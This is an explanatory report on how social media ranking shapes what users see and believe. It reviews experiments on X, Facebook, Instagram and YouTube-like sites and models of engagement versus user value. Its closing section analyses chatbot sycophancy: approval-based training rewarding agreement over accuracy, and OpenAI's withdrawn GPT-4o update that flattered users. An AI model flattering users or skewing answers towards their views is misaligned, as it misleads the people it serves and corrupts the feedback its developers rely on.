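In the 60/40 example, the feedback loop narrowed the user's feed even though the user's tastes never changed. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a recommender designed as if tastes were fixed, when its recommendations actually shift them towards whatever it shows.

To see what this does to the evidence, suppose a user would freely choose topic A 60% of the time, and the feed shows A 95% of the time. If the user's taste moves a tenth of the way towards the feed's mix each week, the user will freely choose A 83% of the time after ten weeks and 95% after a year. Someone who began studying this user after a year would find that the feed matched the user's free choices, and would conclude that the ranking only reproduced a preference. (The numbers are purely illustrative.)

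Lankireddy and colleagues find that systems can polarise users by relying heavily on what already scores well, and that how much systems explore strongly affects users' long-term tastes. In the example, a feed that kept 30% of its places for topic B would move the user's taste no further than 70% A. But the effect of exploration depends on how people respond to what they see. In a 2022 model by Dean and Morgenstern, people move towards recommendations that agree with them and reject the others, so extra posts about B might do nothing.

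Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that preferences and behaviour cause each other. People choose what they like, but they can also come to like what they have been choosing. Franklin and colleagues distinguish mental states about how the world ought to be from those about how it is. Tastes, meaning what someone enjoys or cares about, belong to the first group, and beliefs about what is true belong to the second. Following different accounts changes what reaches someone, even if their tastes and beliefs stay the same.

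### Seven weeks on X

The best evidence on real users comes from an experiment on X that Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran in the summer of 2023 without the company's cooperation (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They randomly assigned active American users to the ranked or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main results cover the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

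Before the study, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The study therefore contains two experiments, one that turned ranking on for chronological-feed users and one that turned it off for ranked-feed users.

Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
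|---|---|---|
| Political | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The largest change was in the sources. News outlets lost more than half their share, while activists and entertainers gained. The average post in the ranked feed also had nearly five times as many likes.

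Ranking shifted the political posts to the right for both groups, rather than towards each user's own side. Conservative posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% of the political posts that Democrats saw, and from 52.4% to 54.2% of those that Republicans and independents saw. If each group's political posts formed a single feed, its entropy would rise from 0.30 to 0.45 bits for Democrats and stay at about 1 bit for the others. By that measure, ranking made Democrats' political exposure slightly broader. In both groups, however, ranking favoured activists on the user's own side more strongly than those on the other side.

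The mix of sources was a little less varied in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues sorted accounts into five types, and the variety was equivalent to having 3.8 equally common types in the chronological feed and 3.4 in the ranked one. This crude measure pools everyone's posts. The study measured political slant and kinds of source, not how many topics or separate sources each person saw, so it can't show whether ranking narrowed the overall range of what anyone saw.

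### Switching ranking on and off

The next table compares the four groups at the end of the study. The first row is the average share of participants' policy priorities that were issues Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
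| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching ranking on raised the first measure by 4.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 8.7, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. The effects in the other rows were in the same direction.

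Switching ranking off had no significant effect on any of these measures. This half of the study had 3,759 participants, compared with 1,206 in the other, so the researchers would almost certainly have noticed if participants' priorities had moved back by 4.7 points.

Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, which is the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own party and towards the other. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these attitudes are too rigid to change in a few weeks.

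The shift in opinion came mainly from Republicans and independents. Democrats' views hardly moved, even though the conservative share of their political posts nearly doubled. Both preference-based explanations can account for this, because in both a distant source has little influence on what a reader decides. The sample was too small to test the difference between the parties reliably.

The shift to the right may not be a general effect of ranking. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that X's algorithm promoted whatever drew engagement, which in that setting happened to be conservative content. The same objective could favour the left on another platform or in another country.

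### From a recommended post to a lasting follow

Gauthier and colleagues propose a mechanism that would explain why switching ranking on had an effect but switching it off did not:

1. The ranked feed shows a user posts by conservative activists whom the user doesn't follow.
2. The user finds some of them engaging and follows them.
3. Their posts now enter the user's chronological feed too, because that feed draws on followed accounts.
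4. The user later switches ranking off but keeps the follows, so the activists' posts keep arriving and the user's opinions stay where they are.

Some evidence supports each step. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially activists, but not liberal accounts or news outlets. At the end of the study, posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in these people's chronological feeds than in those of people who had kept the chronological feed throughout. No such difference existed before the experiment. In the other half of the study, people who switched ranking off ended up following much the same kinds of accounts as people who kept it on.

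But the evidence for the second step is thin. Only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed, so a rise of 3.7 points amounts to about ten people. Also, nobody went through all four steps during the experiment. The evidence on gaining follows came from different people than the evidence on keeping them.

New follows also can't be the main reason that average opinions moved. In the study, only about one participant in ten followed any conservative account. Their opinions would have had to change enormously to shift the whole group's average by 4.7 points. The posts that the ranking showed people are a more likely cause of the initial shift.

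Opinions might also persist even if the accounts people follow don't reinforce them. If the feed convinces someone that crime is a pressing problem, they may still think so after the posts stop. Alternatively, the two halves of the study may have contained different kinds of people, since users had to actively choose the chronological feed. Those who had chosen it were slightly older and better educated, and used X more for news. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but they can't rule out differences in personality, such as a desire for control.

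### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The older experiments on Meta's platforms tested only removing ranking or some of the content it supplied. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports on the three-month chronological-feed experiment during the 2020 American election. The experiment included Facebook users and about 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (2023).

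Figures in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023) imply that replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one cut the time people spent on the platforms by about a fifth. On Facebook, people with the chronological feed saw 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, but 43% less uncivil content. Their political knowledge, positions on issues and feelings about the two parties did not change detectably.

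In a companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) kept the ranked feed but lowered the ranking of content from friends, pages and groups on the user's own political side. Among 23,377 users, this reduced the like-minded share of what they saw from 53.7% to 36.2%. The share from the opposite side rose less, from 20.7% to 27.9%, because the share from politically mixed sources also grew. Three months of the changed ranking had no measurable effect on eight political attitudes, and Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

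The users still seemed to prefer like-minded posts after seeing fewer of them. They were more likely to like, share or comment on each like-minded post they saw, and less likely to engage with each post from the other side. Nyhan and colleagues take this as evidence that an algorithm can't fully counteract people's attraction to agreeable material.

The engagement rates could have changed even if nobody's taste did. When a platform lowers the score of every like-minded post, the ones that still appear are probably those with the highest predicted engagement. Posts from the other side that would previously have ranked too low now appear too. This would raise the engagement rate on like-minded posts and lower it on posts from the other side, as observed, so the rates are weak evidence about taste. People's reports of what they read outside Facebook are better evidence, and these showed that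 their use of like-minded outlets stayed almost the same.

### The emergency measures

Critics dispute what the chronological-feed experiment compared. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ranked feed around the election, partly to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. The 2023 paper did not report these changes. In separate Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during this period.

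Guess and colleagues found 41% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes lowered the ranked feed's figure by 24% throughout the experiment, the difference would have been about 22% without them. That probably overcorrects, because the experiment began on 24 September and, according to University College Dublin, where one of the critics works, the changes began around the start of November. The two studies also defined untrustworthy content differently. The critics are right that the result doesn't describe Facebook's ordinary ranking, but their figures don't show that ordinary ranking favoured untrustworthy content.

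The parties also disagree about disclosure. Courthouse News reported that Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, said Facebook had announced changes publicly but the researchers did not discuss them widely. Meta said it had been forthcoming.

The dispute matters for the findings on opinions because switching from a tamer ranked feed to a chronological one changed less of what people saw. It matters less for the experiment on like-minded content, because both groups had a ranked feed during the same months, though the results still apply to an unusual version of that feed.

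### Choosing from a slanted list of videos

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether one exposure changes the next choice. The experiment used a site that looked like YouTube, with real YouTube videos about gun control and the minimum wage. Participants watched a first video, then chose each next video from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. Some participants got two recommendations that agreed with the last video and two that opposed it, while others got three that agreed and one that opposed.

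The more slanted list made liberals' viewing 6 percentage points more liberal and conservatives' viewing 12 points more conservative. Participants also favoured their own side, but only by 4 to 5 points more than random choice would have produced. In this setting, the list of options affected viewing at least as much as people's political preferences did. However, participants could judge a video's politics from its thumbnail only somewhat better than chance, so they would probably favour their own side more strongly if they could recognise it.

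The results for moderates are more relevant to changes in taste. Liu and colleagues randomly gave them a liberal or a conservative first video. With slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video went on to choose far fewer liberal ones. With balanced recommendations, the first video had no detectable effect on later choices. The first video changed moderates' later viewing only when the system used it to decide what to offer next, not by giving them a lasting taste for similar videos.

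Opinions barely changed. In one of the three studies, slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who began with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. Almost all the other effects on opinion were indistinguishable from zero. A fourth study gave people fixed sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme, and the increase in extremity had no detectable effect.

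Sessions averaged 23 minutes, and the recommendations weren't based on anyone's viewing history. Liu and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out effects over months or years.

### Do the results conflict?

| Experiment | Change | Duration | Effect on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, ranking on | Chronological feed to ranked feed | 7 weeks | Rightward shift on current issues, none on partisanship |
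| Gauthier and colleagues, ranking off | Ranked feed to chronological feed | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked feed to chronological feed | 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer like-minded posts | 3 months | None detected |
| Liu and colleagues | More slanted recommendations | 23 minutes on average | Few and small |

These results are compatible. Both experiments that switched ranking off found no effect on opinions, and the only experiment that switched it on for weeks found an effect. Gauthier and colleagues argue that the results differ because people who had used a ranked feed for years had already been affected by it.

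That is plausible, but two facts count against it. X's ranked feed was the default, so many people on the chronological feed had probably used the ranked one before, yet it still affected them. Nyhan and colleagues also found no difference between newer and long-time Facebook users, although newer users should have had less time to be influenced by the feed.

Gauthier and colleagues find some support in experiments that paid people to leave Facebook, which removes followed accounts as well as ranking. One such experiment, in 2018, reduced a measure of political polarisation. But Cunningham (2023) points out that the largest part of that effect came from a question about how often people had seen news explaining each party's point of view. Without that question, the effect is half as large and statistically insignificant. The experiment mostly showed that people who left Facebook saw less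 one-sided news, which is a change in exposure rather than opinion.

Duration could matter as much as earlier exposure. The Meta experiments measured polarisation after about six weeks on average and found effects below 0.03 standard deviations. American affective polarisation has grown by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years. Cunningham estimates that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments detect, since they are short and leave participants' friends and families on the usual feed. But he doubts social media caused most of the growth. Polarisation began rising about 20 years before social media existed, and other countries show no consistent rise.

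The platforms also differ in how much political content they show. About half of the posts in the X study were political, compared with 13.5% of what participants saw on Facebook, so a change in ranking affects far more political material on X.

Finally, the studies measured different opinions. In the X experiment, opinions shifted on topics in the news that summer, but affective polarisation did not change, which was also the main null result on Facebook. However, Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment by Tiziano Piccardi and others that did change affective polarisation, by moving hostile partisan posts up or down within X's ranked feed. Ordinary ranking may not change the amount of such material enough to have this effect.

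### Taste, belief or follows

The X experiment is good evidence that ranking can change people's opinions and weaker evidence that it can change whom they follow. It doesn't show that ranking changes their tastes. Someone who follows an activist after seeing a recommended post may always have liked that kind of commentary but not known where to find it. In that case, the user's existing preference still explains the choice.

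A change in belief can also change later choices, even if the user's motives stay the same. If ranked posts lower the referendum voter's confidence in L far enough, they change which columnist he chooses next. The adviser model describes that choice correctly but leaves out its cause. Only a change in taste would require a different model of what he wants.

The survey questions don't cleanly separate changes in what people believe from changes in what they care about. A person who moves immigration to the top of a list of priorities may have come to believe that it is rising, or may have started to care more about it. Ranking may also affect beliefs about other people. Northwestern University (2026) describes an eight-week experiment on Bluesky, led by William Brady, in which engagement-based ranking made users worse at perceiving social norms. Users who misjudge what others consider normal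 could change what they post or whom they follow even if their own views stay the same.

The Facebook and Twitter comparisons trace most of the political slant in a feed to the user's choice of friends and accounts. If earlier recommendations led to some of those choices, the comparisons overstate the role of users' own preferences. In the X experiment, switching ranking on for seven weeks led fewer than four people in a hundred to start following conservative accounts, which suggests that the error is modest over that period. Nobody has measured how much it accumulates over ten years of use.

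## Does engagement show what users want?

A ranked feed can misrepresent a user's tastes even if it never changes them. Both preference-based explanations treat clicks as choices and infer what people want from what they choose, which economists call "revealed preference". This is a sensible way to find out which laptop someone prefers, but it is less reliable for finding out whether the football fan really wanted to watch forty clips last night.

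### A user with two selves

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host. A guest who empties a bowl of potato chips may be hoping the host will take the bowl away, but the host assumes the guest loves chips and refills it.

Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as an impulsive self and a reflective self, and count only the reflective self's judgement as what the user wants. Each item has a probability *p* of appealing to the impulsive self, a quality they call "moreishness". If an item does appeal to the impulsive self, the user continues to the next item without deciding to. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay.

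The reflective self gets a value *v* from each item for as long as its interest lasts, and after each item there is a probability *q* that it is still interested. Every item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. A session therefore begins with a worthwhile part, which lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. After that the user has had enough, but impulse carries on for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which is a pure loss of *W*. Adding the two parts gives

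Session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose *v* is 2 and *W* is 1, so each worthwhile item brings a net gain of 1.

| Feed | *p* | *q* | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moreish | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.83 | 0.80 | 10 | 0 |
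| Not moreish, but interesting for longer | 0 | 0.89 | 9 | 9 |

The very moreish feed and the feed that stays interesting longer both produce sessions of nine items, but the user gets nine times as much from the second. A platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. As *p* rises to 0.83, engagement climbs steadily to ten items. Above that, the user foresees a wasted evening and stops opening the app, so engagement drops to zero.

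The feed that maximises engagement thus leaves the user with no net gain, as in Hébert and Zhong's model. In that model, however, users have perfect self-control and the platform seeks attention it can sell. The platform in Kleinberg and colleagues' model tries only to make its users happy, and it fails because it misreads their behaviour.

Moreishness isn't always bad, since gripping items can also be better. If *v* rises with *p*, as in *v* = 2 + *p*, the user's net value increases from 5 to about 6.5 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.55. It then falls, reaching zero when *p* is about 0.9 and sessions last 14.5 items.

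Suppose that a football fan finds an all-football feed very moreish and a mix of football and city politics somewhat moreish. A trial judged by session length would favour the all-football feed, by nine items to six, although the fan gets four times as much value from the mix. But moreish material need not be narrow in this model. A feed that jumps from football to gossip to kitchen accidents could be even harder to put down. The model is therefore a reason to distrust engagement as a measure of value, but it doesn't settle whether relying on engagement makes feeds too narrow or too scattered.

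### What a click leaves out

Clicks can mislead a platform about variety even when users have no self-control problems. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a user who sees two items on each visit and picks the better one, or neither. Popular items are worth 1 on average to every user. Niche items are worth −1 to most users and a great deal to a few. The platform records whether the user picked something, but not how much they enjoyed it.

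When offered two popular items, users pick something on 84% of visits. When offered one popular and one niche item, most users pick something on only 76%. If enthusiasts are rare enough, a platform that maximises engagement will therefore never show a niche item, so it will never learn who the enthusiasts are. Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that starts with one item of each kind and drops the niche one for users who show no interest. For a platform that cares about the long run, the second policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises the total value users receive by 53%.

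The 53% depends on the extreme assumption that the rarer enthusiasts are, the more each of them gains. If one user in a hundred is an enthusiast, a niche item is worth 99 to that user, who gets nearly the whole gain while the other ninety-nine lose a little during the trial period. Real enthusiasts for medieval locks probably don't enjoy them a hundred times as much as other people enjoy comedy. But the platform's mistake doesn't depend on the exact figure. A click is evidence that the user preferred a post to the others on the screen, but not of how much better a post from outside the usual selection might have been.

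### The case for trusting choices

Economists who defend revealed preference can answer that nobody forces people to open these apps. Someone who has come back every day for ten years presumably gets something out of it. It is also unclear why people's plans should override what they enjoy in the moment. And people's statements may be worse evidence than their clicks, because survey respondents lose nothing by describing the reader they would like to be.

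The platforms make a similar argument. Meta and other companies have repeatedly said that users claim to prefer a feed without an algorithm but always engage less when they get one, according to *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026).

Users' return to a feed shows only that it is better for them than no feed. In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app and does so only if the visit is worth it on the whole. The user with the very moreish feed keeps coming back for a net value of 1, when the same five good items could have provided 5. For some people, the feed may be only slightly better than no feed, since Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier.

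A decline in engagement also does not show that users are worse off. If the platform removed all the moreishness from that feed, sessions would shrink from nine items to five, but their value would rise from 1 to 5. The companies' observation therefore fits both accounts.

The doubt about surveys is harder to answer. People do misreport their habits, and it is easy to say you prefer serious news. Asking about particular posts rather than feeds in general helps, because respondents then have something concrete to judge.

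### What users say about their feeds

Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the tweets that Twitter's ranking picked for each participant with those in that person's chronological feed, and asked participants about them. Their audit, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), found that the ranking favoured angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side. Users did not prefer the political tweets it picked, and felt angry or sad when viewing them, as Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) note in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*.

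Milli and colleagues also examined what would happen if Twitter ranked tweets by what users said they wanted. This would reduce anger and hostility but might strengthen the echo chamber. Engagement appears to overstate how much users want hostile posts, but it may not overstate how much they want agreement, so better measures of preference may not broaden what people see.

YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports a September 2026 poll about feeds in general. Americans preferred chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, but the heaviest social media users preferred algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%.

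These figures help explain how poll results can differ from the companies' data. A poll counts each person once, while total watch time counts minutes, so one person who scrolls for three hours a day adds as much to it as eighteen people who scroll for ten minutes each. A ranking tuned to total engagement will mostly suit the heaviest users, who on the whole say they like it.

Their answer also counts somewhat against the two-selves model. If impulse were the main reason for long sessions, the people with the longest sessions should be the most eager to get rid of the algorithm. They may use social media heavily because the ranking suits them, or they may have grown used to it, and a single poll can't separate these explanations. The poll question was also about the order of posts rather than their variety, and someone can want a chronological feed for reasons unrelated to variety, such as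 not missing their sister's photographs.

### When users can adjust the ranking

If ranking narrows what people see against their wishes, people who can control the ranking should use it to see a broader range. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2024) reports a small experiment on this from late 2021. The researchers built a political news recommender with 40,000 American articles, each rated on a five-step scale from −2 (extreme liberal) to 2 (extreme conservative). The system initially estimated each person's politics from a questionnaire on 11 topics. The 102 participants then spent about an hour voting up or down on 30 articles, and the system retrained after every vote.

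Half of the participants could only vote. The other half also had a page of sliders that showed what the system had inferred about them. They could move one slider to change the average political slant of the articles on a topic and another to get more or fewer articles on it.

The recommendations became less politically diverse in both groups. On a scale where 1 is an even spread over the five political ratings, diversity fell by 0.16 among people who could only vote and by 0.17 among those with sliders. Yet the share of articles that participants upvoted barely rose in either group, so the narrower selection didn't clearly please them more.

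The sliders had more effect on how extreme the articles were. Among people whose recommendations began at medium or high extremity, those with sliders moved about 0.4 points towards the centre, while those without hardly moved. Among people who began with the mildest articles, those with sliders ended up with slightly more extreme ones. Participants seem to have steered towards a level they were comfortable with. But this is only suggestive, because none of the differences between the two groups met the stricter standard the researchers set to account for testing several measures.

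The experiment's sliders controlled the average slant on each topic, not the spread around it, so the narrowing it found may not show that people narrow their own reading when they can. A liberal who wanted to read both sides could move the slider to the middle and might get only centrist articles. Many people did move from one end towards the centre and lost diversity as they did. The feedback loop could also have caused much of the narrowing, since each vote retrained the system, which then chose the next article. A slider marked "variety" would have been a better test.

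People also differ in how much variety they want, so a single default can't suit everyone. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues describe a 2010 study by Sean Munson and Paul Resnick in which some people were happiest with a list of mostly agreeable news and others were not.

### Changing the feed without telling the user

Researchers can also change the ranking and observe whether people use the platform less. If users simply wanted hostile or narrow feeds, removing them should reduce use. If use holds steady, the old ranking probably wasn't satisfying a strong preference of either self. A drop in use is harder to interpret, because users may have lost something they valued or just found the feed easier to put down.

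Switching to a chronological feed is a crude version of this test, because it also removes whatever was useful about the ranking. Browser extensions allow finer changes without the company's cooperation. An extension fetches the platform's own feed, sends it to the researchers' server and displays the posts in a new order.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used this method on X with 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for partisan violence. Posts that expressed at least four of them made up about a tenth of what participants saw. After three days without changes, the researchers ran two week-long experiments with different participants, moving these posts down the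 feed in one and adding more of them in the other. Each experiment had its own control group.

People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both confidence intervals come close to zero. Anger and sadness while scrolling changed by about 4 or 5 points on a similar scale, but the difference had disappeared by the final survey.

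Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement, and they suggest that any effect would be small. The rates themselves are less reassuring.

| Share of posts that participants | Control | Fewer hostile posts | Control | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked | 4.96% | 4.15% | 4.48% | 5.46% |
| Reposted | 0.74% | 0.46% | 0.52% | 1.07% |

Likes were 16% lower when feeds had fewer hostile posts and 22% higher when they had more. Differences of that size could be chance in a sample this small, but a platform would care a great deal about them if they were real. The experiment is also a poor test of whether people would have gradually stopped using X, because the researchers had told participants to use it every day.

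### Five rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge is a stronger test because it was larger and ran much longer. Its organisers invited researchers to propose rankings that might be better for society, had judges select three, and added two of their own. Stray, Baker and colleagues tested all five against the platforms' normal ranking from September 2024 to February 2025. The 9,386 participants used Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers, and each person had the same kind of ranking on all three platforms.

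| Ranking | What it did to the feed | Hostility between parties |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | No significant change |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults and outrage | Fell by 0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy expectations about each party | No significant change |
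| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | No significant change |
| Add News | Added news on the user's topics from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | Fell by 0.044 standard deviations |

With the five rankings combined, hostility fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they cooled towards their own. This gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the change equals about two and a half years of growth. Everyone still had the normal feed on their phone, which probably weakened the effect.

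Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The researchers don't know why X was different. The rise means that X's own ranking wasn't maximizing these users' desktop time, so it is hard to argue that X's feed had to be as hostile as it was because users would accept nothing else. On Facebook and Reddit, the old ranking held people slightly longer, but users don't strongly prefer a ranking if losing it reduces their use by less than half a minute a day.

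Users' own reports were less favourable to the new rankings. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations overall, and most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The ranking that combined bridging posts with less toxicity caused no significant decline. These results fit the Twitter audit. Participants didn't seem to mind losing insults and outrage, but they were less happy when the researchers showed them unfamiliar political material.

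That pattern is some evidence that people dislike variety more than they dislike calm, but there are other explanations. Both of the less popular rankings added posts from accounts that users didn't follow, and Challenging Stereotypes removed other posts to make room. News is also often depressing, whatever its politics. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own summary, suggests that the rankings may also have been less popular because nobody had properly tested them on users first. A company with a year to refine Add News might well remove the drawback.

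The two browser-extension experiments provide little evidence about breadth, because both mainly measured how people feel about the other party. A feed can become friendlier while covering fewer subjects, and Add News matched its articles to topics the user already followed. The challenge team recorded 196 million posts that participants saw, but had not analysed their text when it announced the results. Analysing that text could show whether any of the five rankings widened the range of topics and viewpoints, and whether people who saw a wider range used the platforms less.

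### Australia's choice of default

A much larger test may come from Australia, whose Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care on 25 November 2026. According to *My feed, My Way*, the Prime Minister's September announcement of the draft law, platforms will have to send new and existing users a notification offering a choice of default feed, either one that includes personalised recommendations or one that shows the friends and creators they follow. Early reports described this, not quite accurately, as a switch to chronological defaults.

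*Choice, not censorship* (FBC News, 2026) reports that the government calls this a "neutral choice". *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that most experts would have preferred the algorithm to be off until a user turned it on. But the government's version is better for learning what people want, because people who never think about the matter stay with any preset default. For the same reason, the 76% of participants in the X experiment who had been using the ranked feed are weak evidence that people liked it.

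Australians' social feeds have not changed yet. GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026) reports a 12-month transition, during which the communications minister can decide which services must offer the choice and how the controls will work. The September plan also did not specify how platforms should order posts in the followed-accounts feed, so a company might still rank them by predicted engagement.

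The choice should be more informative than a poll because it has consequences. It also fits the two-selves model unusually well, because users decide once, when they are not scrolling, and the app has to respect that decision the next time they open it. If many people choose the followed-accounts feed, keep it and spend less time on the app, that will be good evidence that their earlier engagement overstated what they wanted. The companies' defence will look much stronger if most people choose recommendations when the notification is neutrally worded.

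People who reject recommendations will differ from those who keep them, so comparing the two groups could mislead researchers. They could learn more by following the same people before and after the choice, or by persuading platforms to send out the notifications in random order. Even then, rejecting the algorithm won't necessarily mean that someone wants more variety. In the 2014 Facebook data, friends filtered out more opposing stories than the ranking did. Australians who choose to see only the accounts they follow could get what they want and still see a narrower range of content.

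## Do chatbots trained on user approval follow the same pattern?

A feed shows posts that other people wrote and lets the user pick among them, whereas a chatbot usually composes a single answer for the person who asked. If the football fan asks how large a tax rise the city needs, the chatbot can give the right figure, skew it, make it vague or leave it out. This makes it much more like Crawford and Sobel's columnist than a feed is. For many users its answer is also cheap talk, because checking it would take far longer than asking did.

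The columnist wants every reader to support a higher tax rise. Training on approval rewards a chatbot for leaning towards what each user already thinks, so the direction of its slant varies by user. In that respect it is closer to Mullainathan and Shleifer's editor, who prints a weighted average of the facts and the reader's belief. But the editor has to print one newspaper for everybody, and a chatbot can tailor its answers to each user.

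The columnist also exaggerates more once her readers start to discount what she writes. A chatbot's behavior mostly stays the same until the developer updates it, so a regular user could in principle learn how much it slants its answers and correct for that.

### How approval can reward agreement

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It can arise without developers intending it. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on feedback. The model writes responses to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some of those signals come from people's ratings, or from a second model trained to predict those ratings.

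Suppose users approve of any answer that agrees with them, except when they check it, in which case they approve only if it is correct. A chatbot that is always correct and a chatbot that always agrees give the same answer whenever the user is right. When the user is wrong, the correct answer wins approval if the user checks, and the agreeable answer wins approval if the user doesn't. Agreement therefore earns more approval unless users check at least half of the answers on which they are wrong. If users are wrong 30% of the time and check 20% of answers, the agreeable chatbot gets 94% approval and the accurate one 76%. (These percentages are invented.)

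The users in this example may want only the truth. Like the readers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of reputation, they treat agreement as a sign of quality because they can't judge quality directly. Users who just enjoy agreement would leave the same ratings, so a developer can't tell from the ratings which kind of user it has. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy cites a 2023 study by the AI company Anthropic, in which models trained on human preferences sometimes favoured a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

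*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a chatbot might keep agreeing with users. It models a system that can't distinguish approval from accuracy. When agreeing brings approval, the system takes this as evidence that its answer was right, so agreeing looks like the best policy. A system that always agrees also never finds out how users would have received a well-argued correction, just as a feed without budget posts collects no clicks on them. The theory depends on the system being unable to tell approval from accuracy. Developers also reward correct answers in other ways, and how well those rewards offset users' ratings depends on the weight given to each.

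### The update that OpenAI withdrew

That balance failed publicly in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April and began withdrawing it the following Monday. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it "has potential".

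OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its release process did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the users who tried it had liked it.

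Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that those users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day.

This is good evidence for the view that the platform's objective is to blame, since ChatGPT's behaviour changed within days while its users presumably stayed much the same. It isn't a clean experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once and diagnosed the problem afterwards. Users' preferences were also part of the cause, since a reward based on ratings would not have favoured flattery if users had rated it badly.

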